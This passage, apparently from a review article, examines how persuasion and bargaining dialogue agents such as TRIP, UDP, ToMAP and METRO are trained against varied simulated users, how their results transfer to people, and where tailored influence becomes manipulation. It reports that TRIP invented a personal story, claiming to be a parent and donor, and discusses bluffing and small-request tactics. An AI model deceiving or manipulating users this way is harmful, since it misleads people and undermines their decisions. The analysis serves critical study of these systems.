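The slow start makes sense, because after 400 conversations a planner with 40 partners has trained with each of them about ten times, while PPDPP has trained with its one partner 400 times. A suspicious user can also partly undo what the planner has just learned from a trusting one. PPDPP's later decline looks like overfitting, since further training with one simulated user made it worse at dealing with the others. A developer who stopped after 400 conversations could easily have concluded that a single simulator was the better choice.

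### Practising with difficult users

Drawing every persona equally often spends a lot of practice on users whom the agent can already persuade. He, Liao and colleagues wanted UDP to practise more with the hard ones. They give each of their 16 personas a weight, which determines how often the system draws it. All the weights start out equal, and after each conversation the system changes the weight of the persona it has just used. The rule they print is:

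weight ← weight + 1, if the agent succeeded

weight ← weight − 1, if the agent failed

This rule has the opposite of its intended effect. If the weights start at 10 and the agent succeeds five times with one persona and fails five times with another, the weights become 15 and 5, so the agent will then meet the easy persona three times as often as the hard one. The rule would be worrying as well as inefficient if some users were easy because they were vulnerable.

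The error may be only in the printed formula. PPDPP had succeeded with 82.5% of compassionate users but only 35% of dismissive ones, and UDP's success rate with dismissive users was 20 points higher than TRIP's. That gain would be odd if UDP had practiced mostly on compassionate users, although other parts of UDP could also explain it. He, Liao and colleagues blame too much attention to other types for UDP's slight losses with emotional users and those short of money.

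The weighting had a modest effect. Without it, UDP's success rate in the charity task fell from 59.8% to 56.3%, a difference of about three users in a test set of 80.

Liu and colleagues had already published a rule that works in the intended direction. At regular intervals, their system measures its success rate with each simulator and computes new weights. Leaving out a term that depends on how often the system has practised with that simulator, the rule is:

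weight = 1 / (success rate with this simulator − τ × lowest success rate)

The constant τ controls how strongly the rule favours hard simulators. Suppose τ is 0.5, and the system succeeds 90% of the time with one simulator and 50% with another. The weights are 1 / 0.65 and 1 / 0.25, or about 1.5 and 4, so the harder simulator gets about 72% of the practice.

A system that trains mostly on hard users may get worse with easy ones, so Liu and colleagues designed the sampling to give every simulator some of the practice. For the first 40,000 of 100,000 training steps, the system sampled all four simulators equally often. After that, the hardest simulator got 45% of the practice. The system learned faster than one that sampled them equally throughout, but their results table shows that it did no better with people.

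### Where the idea comes from

Zhang and colleagues claim that larger and more varied populations make an agent more adaptable, citing research on programs that learn to cooperate with each other. Two programs that learn a game together can develop habits, such as always leaving the left side of the board to the partner, and then do badly with anyone who plays differently.

The paper they cite, *Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2020), reaches a more cautious conclusion than this use of it suggests. It compared several ways of making practice partners diverse and found population-based training unreliable when all the players share one goal. Preparing the partners separately, in advance, was simple and worked.

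TRIP's training method, despite its name, resembles the one that worked in cooperative games. Its simulated users are fixed before training starts and don't learn from the agent, so they can't develop shared habits with it. It is less clear whether findings from cooperative games apply to bargaining, where the two sides want different things.

*Diversity Is Not All You Need*, a later study of cooperation, argues that partners should be specialised as well as diverse, each with a distinct way of playing. It also warns that overfitted partners are less useful to practise with. TRIP's simulated users all run on one language model and choose from the same list of resisting strategies, so their behaviour may be less distinct than their personas.

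"Population-based training" is also the name of an unrelated method for tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the step size α). In that method, many copies of a model train in parallel, and the weaker copies periodically receive the weights and settings of the stronger ones, with small random changes to the settings. The population there is the learners, whereas TRIP trains one learner against a population of simulated users.

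### What "general" means here

The 300 test users were new to TRIP, but they were created in much the same way as the training users. They came from the same 20 categories, GPT-4 wrote their descriptions in the same way, and GPT-3.5 played them under the same kind of prompt. Good results on this test show that TRIP can deal with new examples of familiar types, but not that it can deal with users played by a different language model, kinds of resistance that weren't in its training, or people.

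The test also favored TRIP over PPDPP, which had trained against a simulated user without a persona. Some of TRIP's lead could come from having trained against users similar to those in the test. The next section covers how large the lead is and whether it holds with human users.

*MADS* (2025), a later system for generating persuasion dialogues, varies its simulated users by prompting them to behave like a random zodiac sign or a random Myers-Briggs personality type. Both additions made the users' behaviour more varied, and the persuading agent responded by using more strategies per conversation, though not necessarily better ones. Since astrology doesn't predict personality, a persona evidently doesn't have to describe real people to make simulated users' behaviour more varied.

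*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) combines varied simulated users with an estimate of the user's personality, a list of 81 numbers that the system updates on every turn. Its reward depends on the size of the donation and includes a penalty if the user changes their mind, whereas TRIP's reward is 1.0 whenever the user agrees.

Suh and colleagues tested directly how far personas carry an agent beyond its own simulator. They trained several copies of a small assistant to help users with everyday requests, changing only the simulated user. They then tested the copies on a simulator they had held back, a language model fine-tuned on the messages of real chatbot users. The scores, out of 100, were:

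- 73.0 for the assistant that had practised with a plain role-playing model
- 76.8 for the one whose role-playing model received random personas, such as an instruction to be impatient
- 82.8 for the one that had practised with a different simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages

Personas thus closed a little over a third of the gap. The persona-trained assistant had scored 83.8 with the kind of role-playing model it was trained on, so a developer who tested it only on those models would have missed most of the problem. Using a larger language model to play the personas didn't significantly improve the results, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator helped. In a separate trial with 283 people, the assistant trained on plain role-play did no better than the untrained one, but Suh and colleagues didn't include the persona version. Their assistants also had no conflict of interest with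 the user, so variety in the simulated users might matter more or less for a bargaining agent.

Personas may be limited partly because they turn users into caricatures. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that simulators exaggerate the behaviour described in handwritten instructions, and that the degree depends on the underlying model. Phan and colleagues' own simulator, a 9-billion-parameter model, instead learns from human conversations, some of which come with people's reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. From this material, the team derived 13 difficult behaviours, such as judging the agent by criteria the user never mentions, gradually changing the requirements, and refusing to clarify. They then rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours naturally and at suitable moments.

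To find out whether such a simulator makes agents more general, they trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The tasks followed UserRL, a 2025 framework whose practice environments include persuasion and travel planning, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). They then tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with the other agent's 26.1. Although all nine users are still simulated, this is a stricter test than TRIP's because they run on different models, rather than on one model given new descriptions.

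Phan and colleagues achieved a further gain, to 31.1, by using the simulated user's private thoughts. Their simulator writes down what the user is thinking before each reply. After the conversation, another model reads these thoughts and writes a note on how each of the agent's messages could have been better. Training then most strongly reinforces the words in those messages that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the note. The finished agent doesn't see the notes or the thoughts, but it has learned from reactions that the simulated users never voiced. Phan and colleagues used this procedure to make agents more attentive to what users need. A developer could also use it to train a sales agent, with notes on what would have made the user give in.

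## How much does tailoring add, and do the gains carry over to real people?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested TRIP on their 300 new simulated users, and it did better than all five other agents. The table compares it with three of them. One is the language model GPT-3.5 with no planner. Another is ProCoT, which has no trained planner but uses a prompt telling the model to analyse the state of the conversation and choose a strategy before it replies.

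| Agent | Deals closed | Sale-to-list ratio | Donations agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 44.4% | 0.222 | 9.3% |
| ProCoT | 60.4% | 0.231 | 18.3% |
| PPDPP | 58.6% | 0.314 | 32.3% |
| TRIP | 68.9% | 0.410 | 55.3% |

The gain is largest in the charity task, where TRIP persuaded about 69 more of the 300 users than PPDPP did. TRIP also took slightly fewer turns on average (8.5 compared with 9.2).

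The sale-to-list ratio counts a failed negotiation as 0, so it reflects both the prices agreed and the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Dividing the ratio by that share gives the average for completed deals, which is 0.54 for PPDPP and 0.59 for TRIP. For the road bicycle, that means prices of about $208 and $200. TRIP bargained a little harder, but roughly three-fifths of its gain in the ratio came from closing more deals.

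### Does TRIP treat different personas differently?

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that TRIP tailors its strategies is the distance between strategy sequences, since its success rate alone doesn't show tailoring. They used a technique called t-SNE to place similar sequences close together on a map, then measured the distances. Of the six agents, TRIP had the smallest average distance within a persona and the largest between personas. The bare model had the largest within a persona (24.9) and the smallest between personas (13.5).

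Taken literally, the bare model's figures mean that its treatment varied much more among users with the same persona than between users with different personas. Ordinary averages over pairs of points on one map can't differ that much in that direction, so the figure for different personas probably measures something else, such as the distance between the centres of two personas' clusters. If so, each figure can be compared across agents, but an agent's two figures can't be compared with each other. t-SNE also distorts longer distances, so the size of TRIP's advantage means little.

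If an agent tailors its strategies to users' personas, its mix of strategies should vary more between personas than between users with the same persona. He and Liu found this pattern for TRIP in emotional support (0.138 between personas, 0.043 within), but the reverse in the charity task (0.033 between, 0.078 within).

### Varied practice or a user model?

TRIP differs from PPDPP in two ways: it has a user model, and it practised with 40 simulated users instead of one. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues also trained planners with only one of these features, and planners that practised with ten personas. Their results for the charity task fit into a grid, in which PPDPP is the top left cell and TRIP the bottom right:

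| Donations agreed | 1 simulator | 10 simulators | 40 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without user model | 32.3% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| With user model | 44.0% | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Gain from user model | 11.7 points | 0.3 points | 4.0 points |

Varied practice alone added 19 points, while the user model alone added less than 12. Together they added 23 points rather than 31, so the two gains overlap.

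A likely reason for the overlap is that both features teach the planner what users' remarks imply. A planner trained on only one kind of user can't have learned what a remark about money troubles implies, so it benefits when GPT-3.5 explains this. Training on many users who are short of money may have taught it this already.

The finished system's gain of 4 points, or 12 users out of 300, is also uncertain. With samples of this size, the difference between two agents has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true gain could be zero or as large as 12 points. With ten simulators, the gain was a single user. The 19-point gain from varied practice is far too large to be chance, but some of it may reflect how closely the test users resembled the practice ones.

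Zhang and colleagues' discussion makes the user model look more valuable than this. They cite a rise in donations from 32.3% to 44.0% as evidence that it helps TRIP, but those figures are for planners trained with one simulator. In the finished system, adding the user model raises donations from 51.3% to 55.3%. They make the same mistake with the sale-to-list ratio, citing a rise from 0.314 to 0.351 instead of the finished system's rise from 0.388 to 0.410. They correctly conclude that training with varied simulators matters more than the user model.

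In bargaining, the user model's effect is even less clear. Adding it to the planner with 40 simulators lowered the share of deals closed from 69.9% to 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent with a detailed picture of the seller pushes harder for its own benefit, which puts some sellers off. The slightly higher ratio would fit that explanation, but a drop of one point is about three sellers and could easily be chance. With ten simulators, the user model raised the share of deals closed from 63.8% to 67.0% and left the ratio unchanged at 0.354.

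### Other teams' tests

He and Liu's 2025 re-test kept the charity task but changed nearly everything around it. The newer GPT-4o-mini played both the agent and the user, and 80 test users had personas written specifically for decisions about donating. The share of successful conversations was:

- UDP: 59.8%
- ProCoT: 54.3%
- TRIP: 49.5%
- PPDPP: 46.3%
- the bare model: 44.5%

TRIP's lead over PPDPP shrank from 23 points to 3, and ProCoT, which involves no training, overtook TRIP. The bare model's score rose from 9% to nearly 45%, so the users were easier to persuade, the newer model was more persuasive, or both. Either change would leave less room for a planner to raise the score.

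Both teams ran the rival systems themselves, and each had a reason to want its own system to win. Developers also know their own system best and can tune it more carefully. Such a large drop in TRIP's lead is therefore only weak evidence against TRIP, but the same problems make its original lead less convincing too.

UDP's user model seems to have helped more than TRIP's. UDP's success rate fell from 59.8% to 52.5% without the component that predicts the user's reaction, and to 50.0% when the persona guesser was removed too. The two components together therefore added about ten points for an agent that had also practised with varied users. However, He and Liu had trained the persona guesser to recognise the same 16 personas that the test users had, so people who don't fit any of them would be a harder test.

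He and Liu's results for emotional support contain a discrepancy that makes UDP look better. Their main table gives its success rate as 83.2%, compared with 80.8% for TRIP. In their comparison of variants, a version without the reaction predictor scored 83.2%, and the full system scored 79.1%, slightly below TRIP. They suggest that predicting reactions matters less when the agent and the user want the same thing, and that distressed people are harder to predict.

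Han and colleagues tested more directly whether a persuader can persuade an unfamiliar listener. They trained ToMAP's persuaders against one language model, Qwen2.5, and tested them against two others, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. They also trained versions by plain reinforcement learning, without ToMAP's user model. The table shows the listener's average rise in agreement across three collections of topics, on a scale where 100 points separate complete disagreement from complete agreement.

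| Persuader | Listener: Qwen2.5 (used in training) | Listener: Llama 3.1 | Listener: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| with ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Small Llama model, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| with ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

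Both persuaders improved a great deal against the listener they had practised with, and the user model added nearly five points. Against unfamiliar listeners, the results depended on the pairing of persuader and listener. Plain reinforcement learning made the small Qwen model less persuasive with Phi-4 than it had been before training, while ToMAP brought it back only to about the untrained model's level. With Llama 3.1 as the listener, the same persuader did slightly better without the user model than with it.

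The persuader built on the small Llama model carried over well. It beat its untrained version with every listener, and its average of 24.4 points across all three was almost twice that of GPT-4o, a far larger model with no special training in persuasion. A developer who tested only one of the two small models could have badly misjudged how well this kind of training transfers.

Without its estimates of how far the listener agrees with each objection, ToMAP's Qwen persuader averaged 11.9 points against Qwen2.5, compared with 14.7 for plain reinforcement learning. The user model also seems to matter more in longer conversations. Over ten turns, the persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning stopped gaining points, while ToMAP continued to gain and finished more than ten points ahead.

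Yang and colleagues didn't compare METRO with TRIP, but they built their 200 simulated users per task using Zhang and colleagues' scheme of personality traits and decision styles. METRO won a donation from 78% of them and closed 57.5% of deals, compared with 73% and 25% for PPDPP. But it made concessions to close those deals, and its ratio for completed deals was only about 0.33. A cheaper method that gives the model written feedback on past conversations had a higher overall ratio, 0.231 compared with METRO's 0.189.

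The two teams' simulated users behaved very differently despite the shared scheme. PPDPP won a donation from only 18% of agreeable users in Zhang and colleagues' test, but from 98% in Yang and colleagues'. For the bare model, the figures were 6% and 90%. The teams worded their prompts and judged success differently, and such details can evidently matter far more than the persona. A finding that an agent struggles with agreeable people may therefore reflect only one team's prompts.

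### Small trials with people

Zhang and colleagues hired 20 crowdworkers to talk to TRIP, PPDPP and the bare model, and collected 50 conversations for each agent. They report that TRIP did much better than the other two. PPDPP did not consistently beat the bare model. In bargaining, it closed more deals but took more turns.

Fifty conversations are too few to measure any but the largest differences. The standard error of a success rate *p* from *n* independent conversations is

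standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, which gives a margin of error of 14 points either way. For the difference between two agents, the margin is about 20 points. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the 50 conversations cover one task or both. If they cover both, there are about 25 per task, and the margin for the difference grows to 28 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because 20 people produced all the conversations and one person's chats tend to resemble each other.

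In simulation, TRIP led PPDPP by 10 points in bargaining and 23 in persuasion. A trial of this size could easily miss the bargaining lead and might only just detect the persuasion lead. The researchers would have needed about 340 independent conversations per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the bargaining lead. The trial also compares whole agents, so it can't show whether people responded to the tailoring or simply to a better-practised planner.

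Yang and colleagues' human trial is more useful because they published its results alongside those from simulation. Five volunteers, recruited from their research group and other academic colleagues, each had 12 conversations with every agent. The published rates correspond to about 60 conversations per agent in each task. One agent, PRINCIPLES, prompts its model with rules drawn from simulated conversations.

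| Agent | Donations, simulated users | Donations, people | Deals, simulated users | Deals, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 62.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 28.3% |
| ProCoT | 68.0% | 53.3% | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| PPDPP | 73.0% | 63.3% | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| PRINCIPLES | 77.0% | 60.0% | 48.5% | 46.7% |
| METRO | 78.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 48.3% |

METRO comes first in every column, but with people it beat the runner-up by only one or two conversations in each task. Its lead over PPDPP in bargaining fell from 32.5 points in simulation to 10 with people. Its lead over the bare model in the charity task grew from 16 points to 33, although with so few human conversations that increase could be chance. The simulation may therefore have exaggerated some differences between agents and understated others.

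Success rates with simulated users were off in opposite directions in the two tasks. With all eight agents that Yang and colleagues tested, real people were more likely than simulated users to refuse to donate. In bargaining, real people were more willing than simulated users to make a deal with five of the eight agents. No single correction, such as subtracting ten points from every simulated result, would fix both errors.

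But the volunteers may be a poor guide to real sellers. Dividing the ratio by the share of deals, as before, gives about 1.0 for the bare model's completed deals with people, so volunteers who agreed to sell gave the buyer, on average, its full target discount. On the road bicycle, that would be a drop from $285 to $142. Somebody selling their own bicycle would probably hold out for more than a volunteer helping a colleague with an experiment.

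In the other teams' studies, people only read the conversations. In He and Liu's study, three annotators compared UDP's messages with TRIP's in the charity task. The annotators judged UDP's more persuasive in 28% of cases and TRIP's in 15%, and called the rest a tie. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 of ToMAP's debates and infer the listening model's final opinion, which they got exactly right 78% of the time. This confirms that the model's stated opinion usually matches how it argued, but not that a person in its place would have changed their mind.

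### Do simulated users give in when people would?

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated users against ten real people before relying on the simulations. Five experts talked with both groups, and two annotators compared the replies for naturalness and fit with the assigned role. In full conversations, the annotators found the simulated user more natural in 34% of comparisons, the real person more natural in 15%, and the two tied in 51%.

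Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulated users are reliable, but real people can't be less natural than an imitation of them in any sense that matters here. The annotators were presumably favoring fluent writing. A simulated user can write fluently and stay in character, yet still agree to donate after an argument that wouldn't persuade most people. The agent's rewards depend on when the user gives in, so this kind of error would affect what it learns in training.

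Comparisons that could settle the matter are recent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct behavioural comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. The largest since then is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026). In that study, 451 people acted as customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight. 31 language models then played the customer in the same tasks, with the same service agent throughout.

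The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers volunteered details that people left out, and when the agent made a mistake, they politely tried something else instead of complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

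More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and prompting wasn't an easy fix. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings. It made some of the model's habits more human, but the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and its success rates became less realistic.

These customers wanted the agent to succeed, and the people were also playing a role, so the gap may be a different size in bargaining or fundraising. TRIP's simulated users also have instructions to resist, which should make them less cooperative. But those instructions don't specify which arguments should overcome the resistance, and language models seem to differ from people in which arguments persuade them, too.

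*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how LLMs and people judge single persuasive messages. Their judgements of what was convincing agreed only slightly, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 to 0.178 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals, new content and assertive language, and more to signs of credibility and formatting.

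This matters for the charity task, where the planner can choose both "emotion appeal" and "credibility appeal". A planner that practises with listeners who overvalue credibility will earn rewards for citing the charity's record, and learn to do so more often than it should with people. PPDPP's repeated credibility appeals in the published dialogues fit this explanation, though a couple of conversations can't confirm it.

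Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a hint that such appeals might backfire. They had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after every message how much they agreed. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller changes of opinion, both among 32 of their own participants and in 750 debates from an earlier study. This is a correlation, and GPT-5 may have appealed to authority more when a person was already resisting its arguments.

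The ratings after each message also show that about half of the participants hardly changed their minds during the conversation. The others moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 0.44 from where they started on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that checks for success after every turn, as TRIP does in training, could count a success when such a person's opinion had moved furthest, even if that success would have faded a few messages later.

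Ordinary language models didn't reproduce this behaviour well. Moore and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, rate from 0 to 100 how human each listener's replies and changes of opinion looked. Real people averaged 80.0, and a language model told to play the listener averaged 64.7.

Their own simulated listener scored 81.3, but a language model gave that rating, so it is only indirect evidence. The listener stores a probability for the claim under discussion and for a few related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments, each argument raises or lowers the relevant probabilities, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the updated probabilities. This design does address a weakness of plain language models, which have no stored opinion that has to stay consistent from one turn to the next.

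The choice of simulated listener also affected which persuaders appeared effective. A naive persuader moved the plain language model by 0.076 in the intended direction but moved the structured listener by 0.069 in the opposite direction. When Moore and colleagues ranked leading language models by persuasiveness, the order changed with the simulated listener.

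## When does tailored influence become manipulation?

TRIP earns the same reward whether a user donates after weighing good reasons or after hearing from an invented parent. Its success rate therefore can't show whether it manipulates people. Judging that requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. But a lot of influence is neither. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is dressing up for a job interview. The clothes are little evidence of what the applicant is like on other days, yet it would be odd to call dressing up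 manipulative. A definition of manipulation has to separate cases like this from objectionable influence.

### Rival definitions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion, each of which has ideal settings. People's beliefs should be true, and they should attend to those relevant to the decision. Their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone further from these ideals.

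In Noggle's account, the relevant ideals are the influencer's own, by analogy with lying. Someone who says something they don't believe is lying, even if it happens to be true. Likewise, describing starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulative if the speaker thinks the resulting sadness is appropriate. This means that sincere people can't manipulate, however wrong they are. When another philosopher raised the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion, Noggle accepted that such a person, if there are any, doesn't manipulate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, has since widened the account. In a 2025 version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can also be giving in to pressure against one's better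 judgement.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Such influence exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. It can cost them money, but Susser and colleagues consider the harm to people's autonomy deeper.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is overt, since the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that a guilt trip people notice isn't manipulation, because they can resist it like any other pressure, but most people don't use the word that way. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, where the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method gives the target any reason to go along.

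*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which Susser co-authored, was written with AI developers in mind and defines manipulation in terms of a model's outputs. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. Applying this definition requires a judgment about the output's likely effect, but not about the model's intent. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that real conversations can mix manipulation with rational persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites sound research and also shames the client's body.

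They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Honest advice to eat more healthily does no process harm but could, in an unlucky case, lead to an eating disorder. A user who gives 30 cents because of an invented story may never miss the money, but the story still interfered with their decision.

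Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation always does process harm, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. They argue that developers should look for attempts as well as results, because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, but not its results. It is less clear whether a failed attempt harms anyone. It may be disrespectful, but a user who sees through a trick is still reasoning well. Susser and colleagues don't count an attempt as manipulation if the target notices it.

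### Deception, coercion and nudging

Noggle and El-Sayed et al. both treat deception, which means causing false beliefs, as one kind of manipulation among several, since it is possible to manipulate someone with true statements too. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack truthfully reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, because he wants her to be anxious and so easier to bully into visiting his family.

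Coercion removes a person's acceptable options, typically with a threat, and leaves their reasoning intact, whereas manipulation interferes with how they choose among options that remain open. Nagging falls between the two, and some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. By that definition, an agent that asks for a donation on each of ten turns may be manipulative even if it never tricks the user.

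Nudging changes how options appear without removing any of them. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate is nudging the patient towards the operation. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to deliberately bump a rival out of the door.

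A bargaining agent that opens with a price influences the other side, because people tend to judge later offers by the first number they hear. El-Sayed and colleagues list this effect, called anchoring, among the mechanisms that can make AI persuasion harmful. But any buyer has to open with some price, and sellers know that opening offers are low. A tactic's presence on such a list is therefore a reason to look more closely at how an agent uses it, but doesn't prove manipulation.

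### Does tailoring raise the risk?

An agent can manipulate people while saying the same thing to everyone. The argument that tailoring makes this more likely has four premises:

1. The agent's goal differs from the user's.
2. The agent selects its moves by whether they work.
3. It knows which moves work on this particular person.
4. The person can't see the selection.

If all four are true, the agent benefits from manipulation whenever it works better than good reasons, can tailor it to the user, and is unlikely to be noticed doing so. That doesn't mean every tailored message is manipulative.

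In bargaining, the first premise is true by design, since every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller. But sellers know this and can be sceptical of what a buyer tells them. Zhang and colleagues justify tailoring partly as self-defence, arguing that others can exploit an agent that treats everybody alike. That is a fair defence of hard bargaining, but only where people expect a conflict of interest. People who ask an assistant for advice, or who agree to chat about a charity, may not expect one.

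The second premise describes TRIP's training accurately, since nothing in the reward depends on whether the agent's claims are true. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". But good teachers also keep the explanations that work and drop the others. If people mostly respond to good reasons, an agent that keeps what works will mostly give good reasons.

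Unlike TRIP, a teacher also judges an explanation by whether it is true, however well the class responds. TRIP is constrained only by its menu of strategies and whatever honesty its language model has learned, and these didn't stop it from inventing children. How often bad reasons work better than good ones has to be measured, and simulated users may respond differently from people.

One could also object that a planner doesn't intend anything. On Noggle's 1996 account, it can't act manipulatively, even if a human fundraiser typing the same words would, because it has no opinion about which beliefs or emotions are faulty. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the general problem of how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses, including dropping the requirement of intent, speaking only of "manipulation-like"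 influence, and blaming designers who took too little care. The last fits these agents best, because a developer who rewards only donations has decided not to check how the agent gets them.

The third premise overstates what current agents know. It would be more accurate to say that they know a little about which moves work. TRIP's user model added little to the finished system, and language models have done poorly at guessing personality from short conversations.

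Adapting an argument to its audience can also be a good thing. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation and rank it as the least risky of their six groups of mechanisms, and deception and manipulative strategies as the most risky. Someone promoting train travel can reasonably talk about speed to people in a hurry and about emissions to people worried about the climate. A doctor who adapts an explanation to each patient is no less rational than one who gives everyone the same technical one. If a patient can't understand the technical explanation, El-Sayed and colleagues would call it closer to disguised manipulation.

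An agent can use what it knows about a user to find relevant reasons, but also to find weaknesses. El-Sayed and colleagues note that fearmongering may work better on someone prone to anxiety. If an agent learns that a user has children to support, it could suggest a smaller donation or make the user feel guilty about other people's children. The choice depends on the agent's goal and how it selects moves, so the third premise matters mainly because it makes the first two more dangerous.

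As for the fourth premise, users can see every message from the agent and judge its arguments on their merits without knowing why it chose them. But a user who assumes that a chatbot gives everyone the same answer has no reason to allow for its tactics. Human salespeople don't explain their tactics either, but most people know roughly how salespeople work and can allow for it. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long conversations can shift people's views in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these exchanges. By contrast, a shop manager might overhear a salesperson preying on anxious customers.

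Good teachers and doctors also know the people they deal with, and they seldom explain why they picked a particular example. They differ from TRIP in the goal they pursue and the limits on how they pursue it. Salespeople are a harder comparison because some fit all four premises, but people often do accuse salespeople of manipulation.

### Five test cases

The table applies three of the definitions to tactics that dialogue agents use or could use. "Leading astray" refers to Noggle's 1996 account, "hidden influence" to the definition from Susser and colleagues, and "manipulative output" to the one from El-Sayed and colleagues. The verdicts are interpretations, since the definitions were not published with verdicts on these cases.

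| Tactic | Leading astray | Hidden influence | Manipulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a parent and a donor | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes |
| Making a small request before a larger one | Only if the first is meant to give the second undue weight | Probably, if the user misses the connection | Probably, if it exploits a bias |
| Bluffing about the highest price one would pay | Yes | Doubtful, if the seller expects bluffs | Doubtful, if the seller discounts it |
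| Choosing true facts that this user weighs heavily | Only if they deserve less weight | Depends on whether an unseen selection is enough | No, unless the selection misleads |
| Giving advice with an undisclosed sales goal | Yes, if the adviser thinks the goal is relevant | Yes | Yes, if it misleads the user about the advice |

The first tactic is TRIP's invented personal story. A parent who had donated could properly tell the same story, but a program that tells it is falsely claiming to be human and to have something in common with the user. El-Sayed and colleagues list both misrepresented identity and appeals to similarity as ways AI persuades. Blame is harder to assign, because the planner didn't choose the words. A user who knows that the agent is software might not believe the story, but a user who does believe it is still misled.

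METRO has used a small request to prepare for a larger one. This can work because people who have just said yes find it awkward to say no. An agent might also start small because the user can only afford a dollar, and there is nothing wrong with that. The words could be the same in both cases, so a transcript may not show why the agent started small. METRO complicates the question further because it copies what worked before, regardless of why it worked. Klenk's definition of manipulation as carelessness describes this best.

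In the third case, suppose the buyer of the road bicycle would pay up to $200 but tells the seller that $160 is the limit. The buyer is lying, and Noggle considers all lies manipulative. But he also thinks that context can cancel the presumption against manipulation, as with misdirection in games. Bargaining is similar as long as both sides know the rules. The bluff is then either manipulation that isn't wrong or, if the seller discounts it, not manipulation at all. A first-time seller who needs the money for rent may not know the rules, though, and might mistake the agent for a neutral pricing tool. An invented rival offer is harder to excuse than a bluff about one's own limit, because the seller has more reason to rely on it.

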